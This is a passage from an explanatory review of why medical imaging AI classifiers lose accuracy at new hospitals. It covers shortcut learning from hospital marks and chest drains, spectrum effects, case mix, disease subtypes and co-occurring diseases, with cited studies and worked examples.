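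| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced cohort, the images still contained marks of each hospital, but these no longer predicted disease, and the internal and external scores agreed. As the imbalance grew in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. In the most skewed cohort, ranking by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76, higher than that of the network trained on the balanced cohort. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, so the decline from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain than the widening gap between the internal and external scores.

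### Marks within one hospital

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem, since departments differ too. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, did Zech and colleagues discover that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

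*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) measured how much such information can contribute. A network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. Other networks trained on the same images identified the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79).

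To find out what the fracture network was using, the researchers paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one without a fracture from a similar patient, so that the matched characteristics no longer predicted the diagnosis. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner, department, priority and other details of the hospital's workflow, it fell to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is no better than guessing.

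The same researchers ran this test on another team's hip-fracture network, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer characteristics to match on, so the test was less strict. Still, a network may not depend on a shortcut that is available to it, and the only way to find out is to test that network.

Badgeley and colleagues also warn that doctors may count the same fact twice. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the network's output as separate evidence, when that output already reflects similar information from the image. In a simulation, combining the network's output with the patient's details as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the resulting probability could still be badly overconfident for an individual patient.

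### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of an external test

In Zech's data, the hospital predicted the diagnosis imperfectly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks on data in which the source predicted it perfectly. They had few X-rays of the new disease, so they took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed this approach and compared it with a seemingly better one:

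| | COVID-19 images | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408, from figures in scientific papers and other online sources | 112,120, from the NIH |
| Dataset II | 1,596, from several hospitals in the region of Valencia, Spain | 96,270, from one hospital in Valencia |

DeGrave and colleagues call the first design near worst-case confounding. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that the usual corrections don't work when source and disease are perfectly associated, because they need at least some sick and some healthy patients from each source.

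A network trained on Dataset I did very well on unseen images from Dataset I but lost half its predictive performance on Dataset II. Training on Dataset II and testing on Dataset I also produced a large drop, although all the Dataset II images came from one region and one research team published them. The researchers considered other explanations, but simpler models had the same gap. The gap also appeared when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a change in the meaning of the label is an unlikely cause.

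Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the metal letters, the image corners, the diaphragm and the shoulders. To check whether the network used such regions, the researchers swapped the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and recorded the change in the network's log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of disease. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

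Putting the COVID-19 image's letter on the negative image raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, enough to move a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. Only four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Putting the negative image's letter on the COVID-19 image lowered the log odds by 5.63, more than any random patch did. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network can respond strongly to such marks but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

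External testing can miss some shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back, in images from hospitals it was not trained on. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, the shortcut will raise the external score too. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patient positioning carried over between their datasets. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They infer this from the half of the performance that disappeared in external testing plus an unmeasured part of what remained, but the logic is sound. Although a poor external result is a clear warning, a good one may only reflect a shortcut present at both hospitals.

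DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Chest drains

Signs of treatment look much the same at every hospital. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after this treatment, so a network can score well by finding the tube. This is a form of data leakage, because doctors insert the drain only after making the diagnosis.

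*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection. A radiologist examining the network's errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present. The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated, rather than on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

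The gap does not prove that the network relied on drains. Some of the difference could arise in a network that used only the appearance of the lungs, because doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see. A stricter test would include patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested them on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. None of their healthy test patients had a drain.

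| Pneumothorax patients in the test | CheXpert (internal) | ChestX-ray14 (external) |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with drains | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

When the model was moved to another hospital, its performance fell by about 0.04 when all the patients had drains and by 0.11 when none did. A hospital that tested the model mainly on treated patients would conclude that it transfers well, and might then install it in the emergency department, where new patients arrive without drains. Zech and colleagues had warned that a model exploiting common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

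### Whether newer models avoid these shortcuts

Developers train many newer models on very large collections of images and text, then adapt them to particular tasks. In chest radiology, one family of these models follows CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with their descriptions, here radiologists' reports. A shortcut in such a model matters more than one in a single classifier because, as *SHORTKIT-ML* notes, it can spread to every task the model is adapted for.

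Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested how well six CLIP-based models detected pneumothorax. Five did better when the sick patients had chest drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax poorly overall. General-purpose models can have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a small experiment in which one such model had to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that most influenced its answers was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

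Researchers have also tried to locate shortcuts inside the networks, where early layers usually respond to simple textures and later ones to more complex shapes. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added artificial shortcuts to pneumothorax images from CheXpert. One was faint noise across the whole image, as a scanner might produce, and another was a small square that stood in for a hospital tag or a treatment device. When the square always accompanied the disease in training, the network detected every sick patient with the square and none without it. The effect weakened as the square accompanied the disease less consistently.

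They then attached a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the diagnosis from one layer's output alone, to each of several layers. They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its probability from 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5. The noise made the probes on the earliest layers overconfident, whereas the square had little effect until the later layers.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP, one of the six models that Sourget's team tested. They kept its image network fixed and attached 17 probes, one to each of its 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. They trained the probes to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, and pneumothorax and enlarged hearts in PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave's negative images. The final probes reached AUCs of 0.84, 0.88 and 0.91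 respectively, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated.

On ChestX-ray14, the pneumothorax probes' confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as the late pattern of a localised shortcut, in this case a chest drain. On PadChest, confidence rose at block 3, which they link to differences between two makes of X-ray machine. Both results fit Boland's experiment, with scanner traces in early layers and devices in late ones.

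However, the evidence for this is weak. After block 13, confidence rose for pneumothorax patients both with and without drains, so these layers may be where the network distinguishes the disease. Patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax showed higher confidence than those with neither, but the measure doesn't separate confidence in disease from confidence in health, so the probe could have been more certain that they were healthy. The drain labels for these patients came from another network, which had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

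The PadChest result is weaker still. Only 0.4% of the patients had a pneumothorax, and only four of those in the test set had been scanned on one of the two makes of machine. A probe that gave every patient a probability of 0.4% would have a confidence of 0.496 without using the image. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers and add that one make of machine also printed an "R" in the corner, so they couldn't tell whether the cue was diffuse or localised.

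Drains had only a small effect on MedCLIP's accuracy, with an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without. The group with drains included patients with and without pneumothorax, so finding the tube could not help to separate them, although it could in Oakden-Rayner's comparison. The small effect therefore doesn't mean that MedCLIP depends less on drains than older networks.

Finding a shortcut inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and uses many "attention heads" to determine how much each patch contributes. One head focused on text in the corner in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 X-rays from ChestX-ray14. When the researchers painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention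 to the lungs rose by half in these images and didn't change in the others. After further training on X-rays, the head still focused on the text in 98% of the images where it had done so before.

They then disabled this head in a network trained to diagnose chest diseases. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had concentrated on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. Disabling two more heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, so removing a few heads is not enough. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that this classifier hardly uses the text. The head already detected high-contrast corners in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, which have nothing to do with hospitals. Changing the text and recording the diagnosis, as DeGrave and colleagues did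 with the metal letters, would help to decide between the two explanations.

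## Differences in who is scanned and in the form the disease takes

A classifier that ignores hospital marks and chest drains can still lose accuracy when it moves to another hospital. Hospitals differ in case mix, which covers their patients' ages, how ill they are, their other illnesses and the reasons for the scan. The same model will get worse results at a hospital with harder cases. Patients with the same diagnosis can also show different signs (disease heterogeneity), so the most useful features may differ between hospitals.

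### Why clear cases make a test look better

Developers often compare patients who have an established diagnosis with healthy volunteers, because both groups are easy to find and label. A clinic sees many patients with early disease, and many of its patients without the disease have another condition that resembles it.

Suppose that a model scores brain scans by how much the hippocampus has shrunk. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for healthy volunteers, 0.5 for people with another memory disorder, 1 for early Alzheimer's disease and 2 for established Alzheimer's. The AUC for any two groups is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between their averages and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. These invented groups give four AUCs:

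| | Against healthy volunteers | Against another memory disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Established Alzheimer's | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Early Alzheimer's | 0.76 | 0.64 |

A developer who compares established patients with volunteers will report 0.92. A clinic with equal numbers of all four groups will measure the average of the four figures, 0.79, although the model and the disease are the same.

Differences of this kind are spectrum effects, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. Many researchers still use the older name, "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "effect" because the variation is inherent in testing different groups of people. They note that many diseases are a continuum with a cut-off. Every test has some error, mostly for people close to the cut-off, so its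 accuracy depends on how many such people are in the sample.

One simulation compared the same test in two populations, both with a prevalence of 20%. When people were spread smoothly along a continuum from healthy to sick, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When sick and healthy people formed two separate clusters, as happens when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and controls from the community, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%.

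In one article's example, a doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of his patients with coughs and colds have. A report that compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people attending an orthopaedic clinic put the test's sensitivity and specificity both at 97%. With those figures, a patient of his who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. A report on the general population put sensitivity at 72% and specificity at 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both calculations already use the 10% prevalence, so correcting for prevalence can't close the gap, which arises because the two reports tested different kinds of patient.

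An external test can miss the problem too, if the researchers choose patients at the new hospital in the same way. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* (2026) shows this with non-imaging models that predict flare-ups of mild asthma. Models built and tested on selected cases and controls had an average AUC of 0.85 at both the original health system and another one. Models built and tested on an ordinary cohort had average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71, respectively. Both designs held up externally, but the higher score comes from a comparison that no doctor faces in practice.

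### Separating harder patients from a worse model

A lower AUC at a new hospital may mean that patients with and without the disease are harder to tell apart there, or that the relationships the model learned no longer hold. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) propose comparing the new patients with those used to develop the model before interpreting the score.

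Debray and colleagues train an additional "membership model" to predict whether a person comes from the development data or the new data, using at least the original model's predictors and the outcome as inputs. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the groups are nearly indistinguishable, and good performance in the new data shows only that the original result is reproducible. If the membership model separates the groups well, good performance is evidence that the original model works for a different kind of patient, which they call transportability.

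They also compare how widely the model's predictions, expressed as log odds, are spread in each group. A wide spread means that many patients are at very high or very low risk, which makes them easy to rank, so the AUC should be higher. They then measure the model's AUC and calibration in the new data and interpret them together.

Their example is a model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, which uses a blood test and seven patient characteristics such as recent surgery and swelling of the calf:

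| Patients | Number | With a clot | Membership AUC | Model's AUC | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | | 0.79 | |
| Study 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | Too high |
| Study 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | About right |
| Study 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | Too low |

The AUC was higher in the two studies whose patients differed most from the development group, as expected from the wider spread of predictions. The model was not ready for use in secondary care despite its high AUC there, because the observed odds of a clot were nearly twice the predicted odds. Debray and colleagues recommend recalibrating it and suspect that it lacks predictors that matter in that setting.

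When this method is applied to images, it is better to give the membership model facts about the patients, such as age, disease severity and the reason for the scan, than the X-rays themselves. A model given the X-rays could identify the hospital almost perfectly, as the network built by Zech and colleagues did, even if the patients were identical.

A benchmark AUC measures the effect of case mix. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes it as the AUC to expect in the new patients if the model is correct. Suppose a model at its original hospital gives half the patients a 90% probability of disease and the other half 10%. If those probabilities are right, nine in ten sick patients are in the high group and nine in ten healthy patients are in the low group. When each sick patient is paired with each healthy one, the sick patient has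 the higher probability in 81% of pairs and the same probability in 18%. A tie counts as half, so the expected AUC is 0.90.

At another hospital the signs of disease are fainter, and the model gives half the patients a 60% probability of disease and the other half 40%. Even if these probabilities are right, the expected AUC is only 0.60. If the hospital measures 0.60, it can attribute the whole fall from 0.90 to case mix. If it measures 0.52, case mix explains 0.30 of the fall, and the remaining 0.08 comes from the model fitting the new patients badly.

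The benchmark is calculated from the model's predictions, without the patients' actual diagnoses. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* points out that wrong coefficients therefore don't distort it as a measure of case mix. The benchmark can still mislead for neural networks, which are often overconfident. A network that gives everyone a probability near 0% or 100% will have a high benchmark however hard its patients are to diagnose. The same paper proposes a version that first recalibrates the predictions on the new data. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, also aim to separate the effects of case mix from those of wrong coefficients, by standardizing the test patients to a target population.

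### Alzheimer's classifiers in memory clinics

de Vos, Schouten and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients*, moved classifiers from clear cases to a clinic. They trained them on 76 people with Alzheimer's and 173 healthy older people, all scanned on one machine in Graz, Austria. They then applied them to 189 patients at four Dutch memory clinics. Of these, 61 had Alzheimer's and 61 had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that often comes before dementia. The other 67 had memory complaints but met the criteria for neither diagnosis.

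| Measurements used | Graz: Alzheimer's against healthy people | Clinics: Alzheimer's against memory complaints | Clinics: Alzheimer's against mild impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter density | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Cortical thickness | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| All anatomical measurements | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Diffusion MRI, which shows white matter | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The clinic patients were harder to separate into those with and without Alzheimer's. People with mild impairment are closer to Alzheimer's than healthy volunteers are, and the clinics' Alzheimer's patients were less severely ill than those in Graz. The clinics' Alzheimer's patients averaged 24.0 points out of 30 on a standard test of memory and thinking, compared with 20.4 for those in Graz.

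At the threshold of 0.5, the model with all anatomical measurements labelled about half of the patients with mild impairment as having Alzheimer's. The clinics had attributed the impairment to Alzheimer's, so many of these patients probably had the same disease at an earlier stage, and it is debatable whether to call these results false alarms. The AUC of 0.70 partly measures how well the model reproduces the cutoff doctors chose on a continuum of severity.

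Case mix also changed which measurements worked best. Cortical thickness had the highest AUC of any single measurement type in Graz and received the most weight in the combined anatomical model, but grey matter density did better in the clinics. Diffusion MRI's performance fell the most between Graz and the clinics. De Vos and colleagues suggest that white matter changes mostly come late in Alzheimer's, so they would help identify the Graz patients but be of little use for people at an earlier stage. If so, a network should use white matter when trained in Graz but ignore it when trained in the clinics.

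Differences between scanners could also explain the fall, because diffusion MRI is sensitive to them. The researchers used statistical software to remove these differences among the four clinics. They could not do the same between Graz and the clinics, because the two sets of patients had different diagnoses and the researchers could not tell which differences came from the machines. They conclude that they cannot attribute the fall to any one cause.

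The clinic scores may even be higher than they would be in ordinary use. The software that adjusted for differences between scanners used each patient's diagnosis, which a clinic would not have for a new patient. The study also excluded people with dementia from causes other than Alzheimer's, whom memory clinics have to distinguish from people with Alzheimer's.

### A trauma centre with slightly older patients

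Spectrum effects can also raise the number of false alarms. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviews six imaging models, including a network from a 2022 Radiological Society of North America competition to detect neck fractures on CT scans. In an external test on 100 scans from a trauma centre, half of them with fractures, the network's sensitivity was 86%, compared with 85% in the competition data, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. It wrongly flagged 15 of the 50 patients without a fracture, compared with about three expected from its specificity in the competition.

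With only 50 such patients, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, but chance alone can't explain the fall from 94%. An unsuitable threshold can't fully explain it either, because the AUC also fell, which means the network was worse at separating patients with fractures from those without. *SpineMAE*, which presents a newer fracture network, lists the earlier network's AUC as 0.95 in the competition data and 0.85 at the trauma centre.

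Suleman and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the age of the new patients, whom they call "elderly". Worn and misaligned vertebrae do become more common with age and can look like fractures. But the trauma patients were 58 years old on average, and *Performance of the Winning Algorithms of the RSNA 2022 Cervical Spine Fracture* gives an average of 53 for the competition's test set. A gap of about five years seems too small to produce five times as many false alarms. The patients may have differed in other ways, and so may the scanners. The drop occurred even though the competition's scans came from 12 institutions on six continents.

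The trauma-centre sensitivity of 86% is measured per patient, and a patient counts as detected if the network flags any vertebra. For individual vertebrae, *SpineMAE* reports a sensitivity of only 58%. A network can therefore get the diagnosis right while missing one of the patient's fractures or flagging the wrong bone.

### Age, sex and what the doctor already knows

Some patient characteristics are visible in the image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to identify them. For sex, the AUC was 1.00 in two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and 0.96 in their own cohort of 1,296 patients with severe breathing failure at a Michigan hospital. For whether a patient was older or younger than about 60, it was 0.90 and 0.95 in the public collections but 0.72 in the smaller Michigan cohort.

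A network that can recognise age can use it to predict disease, and this may be legitimate. Older people are at greater risk of many diseases, so a network that takes age into account will give more accurate probabilities wherever the same relationship holds. Jabbour and colleagues make this point and limit their criticism to relationships that don't carry over.

In one study, researchers built a training set in which age above or below 63 matched the diagnosis of heart failure exactly. They then tested the network on 111 patients for whom age and heart failure were unrelated, and the AUC was 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). To reduce the effect of the skew, they trained the network first on public image collections, then on pneumonia in patients without the skew, and finally adjusted only its last layer on the skewed data. This raised the AUC to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92).

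Much of that gain came from training on more X-rays. When the researchers first trained the network on only the public collections, retraining all of it on the skewed data gave an AUC of 0.71, and retraining only the last layer gave 0.78. The final network's heart-failure scores also still depended somewhat on age, separating older from younger test patients with an AUC of 0.73.

Training on data skewed by age clearly harmed performance in both public collections, but in the Michigan cohort the difference from balanced training could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). Skew by sex had a large effect in all three. In MIMIC-CXR, a pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.78 after balanced training and 0.53 after training in which sex matched the diagnosis. Real hospitals rarely have a skew this complete, so the loss will usually be smaller.

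Doctors know a patient's age and sex before they look at the scan, and usually much of the medical history. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, measured how the accuracy of a chest X-ray network depends on that history. They used MIMIC-CXR patients with earlier hospital stays and trained text models to predict each X-ray finding from the earlier discharge summaries alone. These models reached an AUC of 0.75 for oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.71 for pneumothorax, but only 0.59 for pneumonia.

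The researchers then divided 20,770 test images by this prior risk. For oedema, the X-ray network's AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.74. The same network is therefore likely to have a lower AUC at a hospital that admits many patients with long histories of heart and lung disease than at one with healthier patients.

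Using a single threshold for all patients made the difference harder to notice. The network gave high-risk patients higher scores as a group, so it detected a larger share of their true cases but also raised more false alarms among them. The network would seem to perform best on high-risk patients if sensitivity were the only measure, even though it was worst at distinguishing those with the disease from those without it in that group.

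Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network was partly inferring the patient's history. They paired each X-ray that showed a finding with one that didn't, from a patient with nearly the same prior risk, so the history could no longer help. The AUC fell for all 13 findings, including from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion and from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax. Badgeley and colleagues found a larger loss for hip fractures, where matching reduced the AUC to about 0.5, so the chest network evidently uses more than the history.

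The pairing also made the task harder in another way. Because few patients had any given finding, it kept nearly all of them and discarded most of the low-risk patients without the finding. The comparison patients who remained were those whose history pointed towards the disease, and whose lungs may look abnormal for related reasons. Their second method keeps every image but weights it by

w = P(Y) / P(Y|C)

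where P(Y) is the overall frequency of the patient's actual label and P(Y|C) is the probability of that label given the prior risk C. If 20% of all patients have oedema, a patient who has it despite a prior risk of 5% counts four times, and one with a prior risk of 60% counts a third. After this weighting, the AUC was again lower for all 13 findings, but the fall was statistically significant for only six. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the loss comes from shortcuts and how much from images that are simply harder to read.

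### When the disease takes different forms

Differences in severity or age change how hard patients are to diagnose, but a disease can also affect different parts of the body in different patients. In typical Alzheimer's, both the hippocampus and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, shrink. In the limbic-predominant form, the damage is concentrated in the hippocampus and nearby structures, while the cortex is relatively intact. In the hippocampal-sparing form, the damage is concentrated in the cortex, while the hippocampus is relatively intact. People with this form tend to be younger when they fall ill, and their first symptoms are more often problems with language, vision or planning than with memory. A clinic for younger patients will therefore see a higher proportion of them than a general memory clinic.

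Subtypes affect the best possible model through the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an image points towards disease. If a disease has two forms, A and B, the ratio for any image is an average:

likelihood ratio = (share of A × ratio for A) + (share of B × ratio for B)

Each form's share is the proportion of sick patients who have it, and its ratio compares how often such an image occurs in patients with that form and in people without the disease. For example, leaving out the typical form of Alzheimer's, suppose that the limbic-predominant and hippocampal-sparing forms make up 80% and 20% of Alzheimer's patients in clinic 1, but 20% and 80% in clinic 2.

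| Scan | Ratio, limbic-predominant | Ratio, hippocampal-sparing | Overall, clinic 1 | Overall, clinic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken hippocampus, normal cortex | 8 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Normal hippocampus, shrunken cortex | 0.5 | 8 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

If half of each clinic's patients have Alzheimer's, a shrunken hippocampus with a normal cortex means an 87% probability of disease at clinic 1 and 67% at clinic 2. A shrunken cortex with a normal hippocampus means 67% at clinic 1 and 87% at clinic 2. A well-trained network will therefore respond more strongly to the hippocampus at clinic 1 and to the cortex at clinic 2. Each network is right for its own clinic's patients, but if the clinics exchanged networks, both would get wrong probabilities, even though neither network uses a shortcut.

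A model can score well on average and still fail patients with the rarer form of a disease. If it trains on few such patients, it may never learn their signs properly, and this will barely lower its overall score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who compared pneumothorax patients with and without chest drains, call the problem hidden stratification: a diagnosis contains unlabelled subgroups, and the model does much worse on some of them than it does on average. Rare subgroups and those with subtle signs are at particular risk.

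Hidden stratification can also make a stable model appear to fail. Suppose that a model detects 95% of patients with subtype A and 60% of patients with subtype B, and that two hospitals each test it on 1,000 patients with the disease:

| | Hospital 1: 80% subtype A | Hospital 2: 20% subtype A |
|---|---|---|
| Subtype A patients detected | 760 of 800 | 190 of 200 |
| Subtype B patients detected | 120 of 200 | 480 of 800 |
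| Overall sensitivity | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The overall sensitivity falls by 21 percentage points, but a patient with either subtype has the same chance of detection at both hospitals. Retraining the model because it seemed to have stopped working at hospital 2 would be a response to the wrong problem, since the model was already missing 40% of subtype B patients at hospital 1, where there were too few of them to lower the average much. A smaller test at hospital 1 would have provided only weak evidence of this. Among 100 sick patients, only about 20 would have subtype B, and if the model detected 12 of them, its true sensitivity for the subtype could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

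If hospital 2 knows its patients' subtypes, it can calculate the sensitivity it should expect, 0.67, before it tests the model. A result close to 0.67 means that the mix of subtypes explains the fall. A result of 0.50 would mean that the model also does worse on at least one subtype than it did at hospital 1, perhaps because of the scanner. Many imaging collections can't be used for this calculation because they record only whether a patient has the disease, not which subtype.

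## Diseases that occur together

A patient with heart failure may have an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them, and may then catch pneumonia. A classifier therefore often has to detect one disease in patients who also have others. How many others depends on the hospital. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, counted the findings in four public collections of chest X-rays:

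| Share of X-rays | NIH | MIMIC-CXR, Boston | CheXpert, Stanford | PadChest, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 10.0% | 16.1% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Enlarged heart | 2.4% | 21.1% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Oedema | 0.4% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| No finding | 58.0% | 20.8% | 18.7% | 50.2% |

The comparison is rough because the X-rays were not selected or labeled the same way in every dataset. For the NIH dataset and Stanford's CheXpert, the researchers kept only X-rays taken from back to front, a view that usually requires the patient to stand. Only the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR labels came from the same software.

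Another disease can serve as evidence for the one the classifier is looking for, hide it, or change how much weight its signs deserve.

### One disease as evidence for another

Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026) report in *C2A* that 51% of X-rays with oedema in CheXpert's training data also showed an effusion, and 64% of those with consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) also showed atelectasis. They counted uncertain mentions as positive, so some of the overlap may come from reports where the radiologist couldn't decide between two findings.

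If a network detects effusions easily, it can use them to predict oedema. How much an effusion should raise the probability of oedema depends on how common effusions are in patients without oedema. Suppose that 20% of patients at each of two hospitals have oedema, and half of the patients with oedema have an effusion. Among patients without oedema, 10% have an effusion at a general hospital, compared with 40% at a cancer centre, where tumours cause many effusions. An effusion then raises the probability of oedema from 20% to about 56% at the general hospital, but only to about 24% at the cancer centre.

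| | General hospital | Cancer centre |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion in patients with oedema | 50% | 50% |
| Effusion in patients without oedema | 10% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of an effusion | 5 | 1.25 |
| Probability of oedema, given an effusion | 56% | 24% |

The general hospital's model would badly overestimate oedema at the cancer centre, although oedema leads to effusions equally often at both.

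Relying on co-occurring diseases can also inflate a model's test score. *Co-occurring Diseases Heavily Influence the Performance of Weakly Supervised Learning Models* (2022), a study of chest CT, compared networks that looked for one disease with a network that looked for several. For lung nodules (small round growths), the single-disease network had the higher AUC. But many patients with nodules also had larger, more visible diseases, and the study concluded that the network was detecting those instead.

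Commercial products raise more false alarms when a patient has several findings. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* reports on four products and 2,040 patients:

| Specificity of the four products | Normal X-ray or one finding | Four or more findings |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease (such as pneumonia) | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pleural effusion | 95–100% | 65–92% |
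| Pneumothorax | 99–100% | 96–99% |

Either learned associations or visual resemblance could explain this. Oedema, effusion and collapsed lung all make the lung look whiter, as airspace disease does, whereas a pneumothorax makes part of the chest look darker. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

### One disease hiding another

An effusion can cover the lower part of a lung and hide a patch of pneumonia there, which makes a scan without a visible patch weaker evidence against pneumonia. Suppose a patch is visible in 80% of patients with pneumonia and something similar appears in 10% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio of seeing no patch is then 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with no visible patch has about a 5% chance of having it.

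If an effusion hides half of the patches that would otherwise be visible, only 40% of patients with pneumonia have a visible patch. The ratio becomes 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the same patient's chance of pneumonia rises to 14%. A network that ignores the effusion will estimate 5% whether or not the patient has one. It will make this mistake more often at a hospital with Stanford's rate of effusions than at one with PadChest's.

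An ordinary test may not reveal the mistake. If the labels come from radiology reports, and the radiologist couldn't see the pneumonia either, the X-ray is labeled negative and the network's low probability looks correct. Detecting the mistake requires a diagnosis from another source, such as a CT scan.

### One disease changing the value of another's sign

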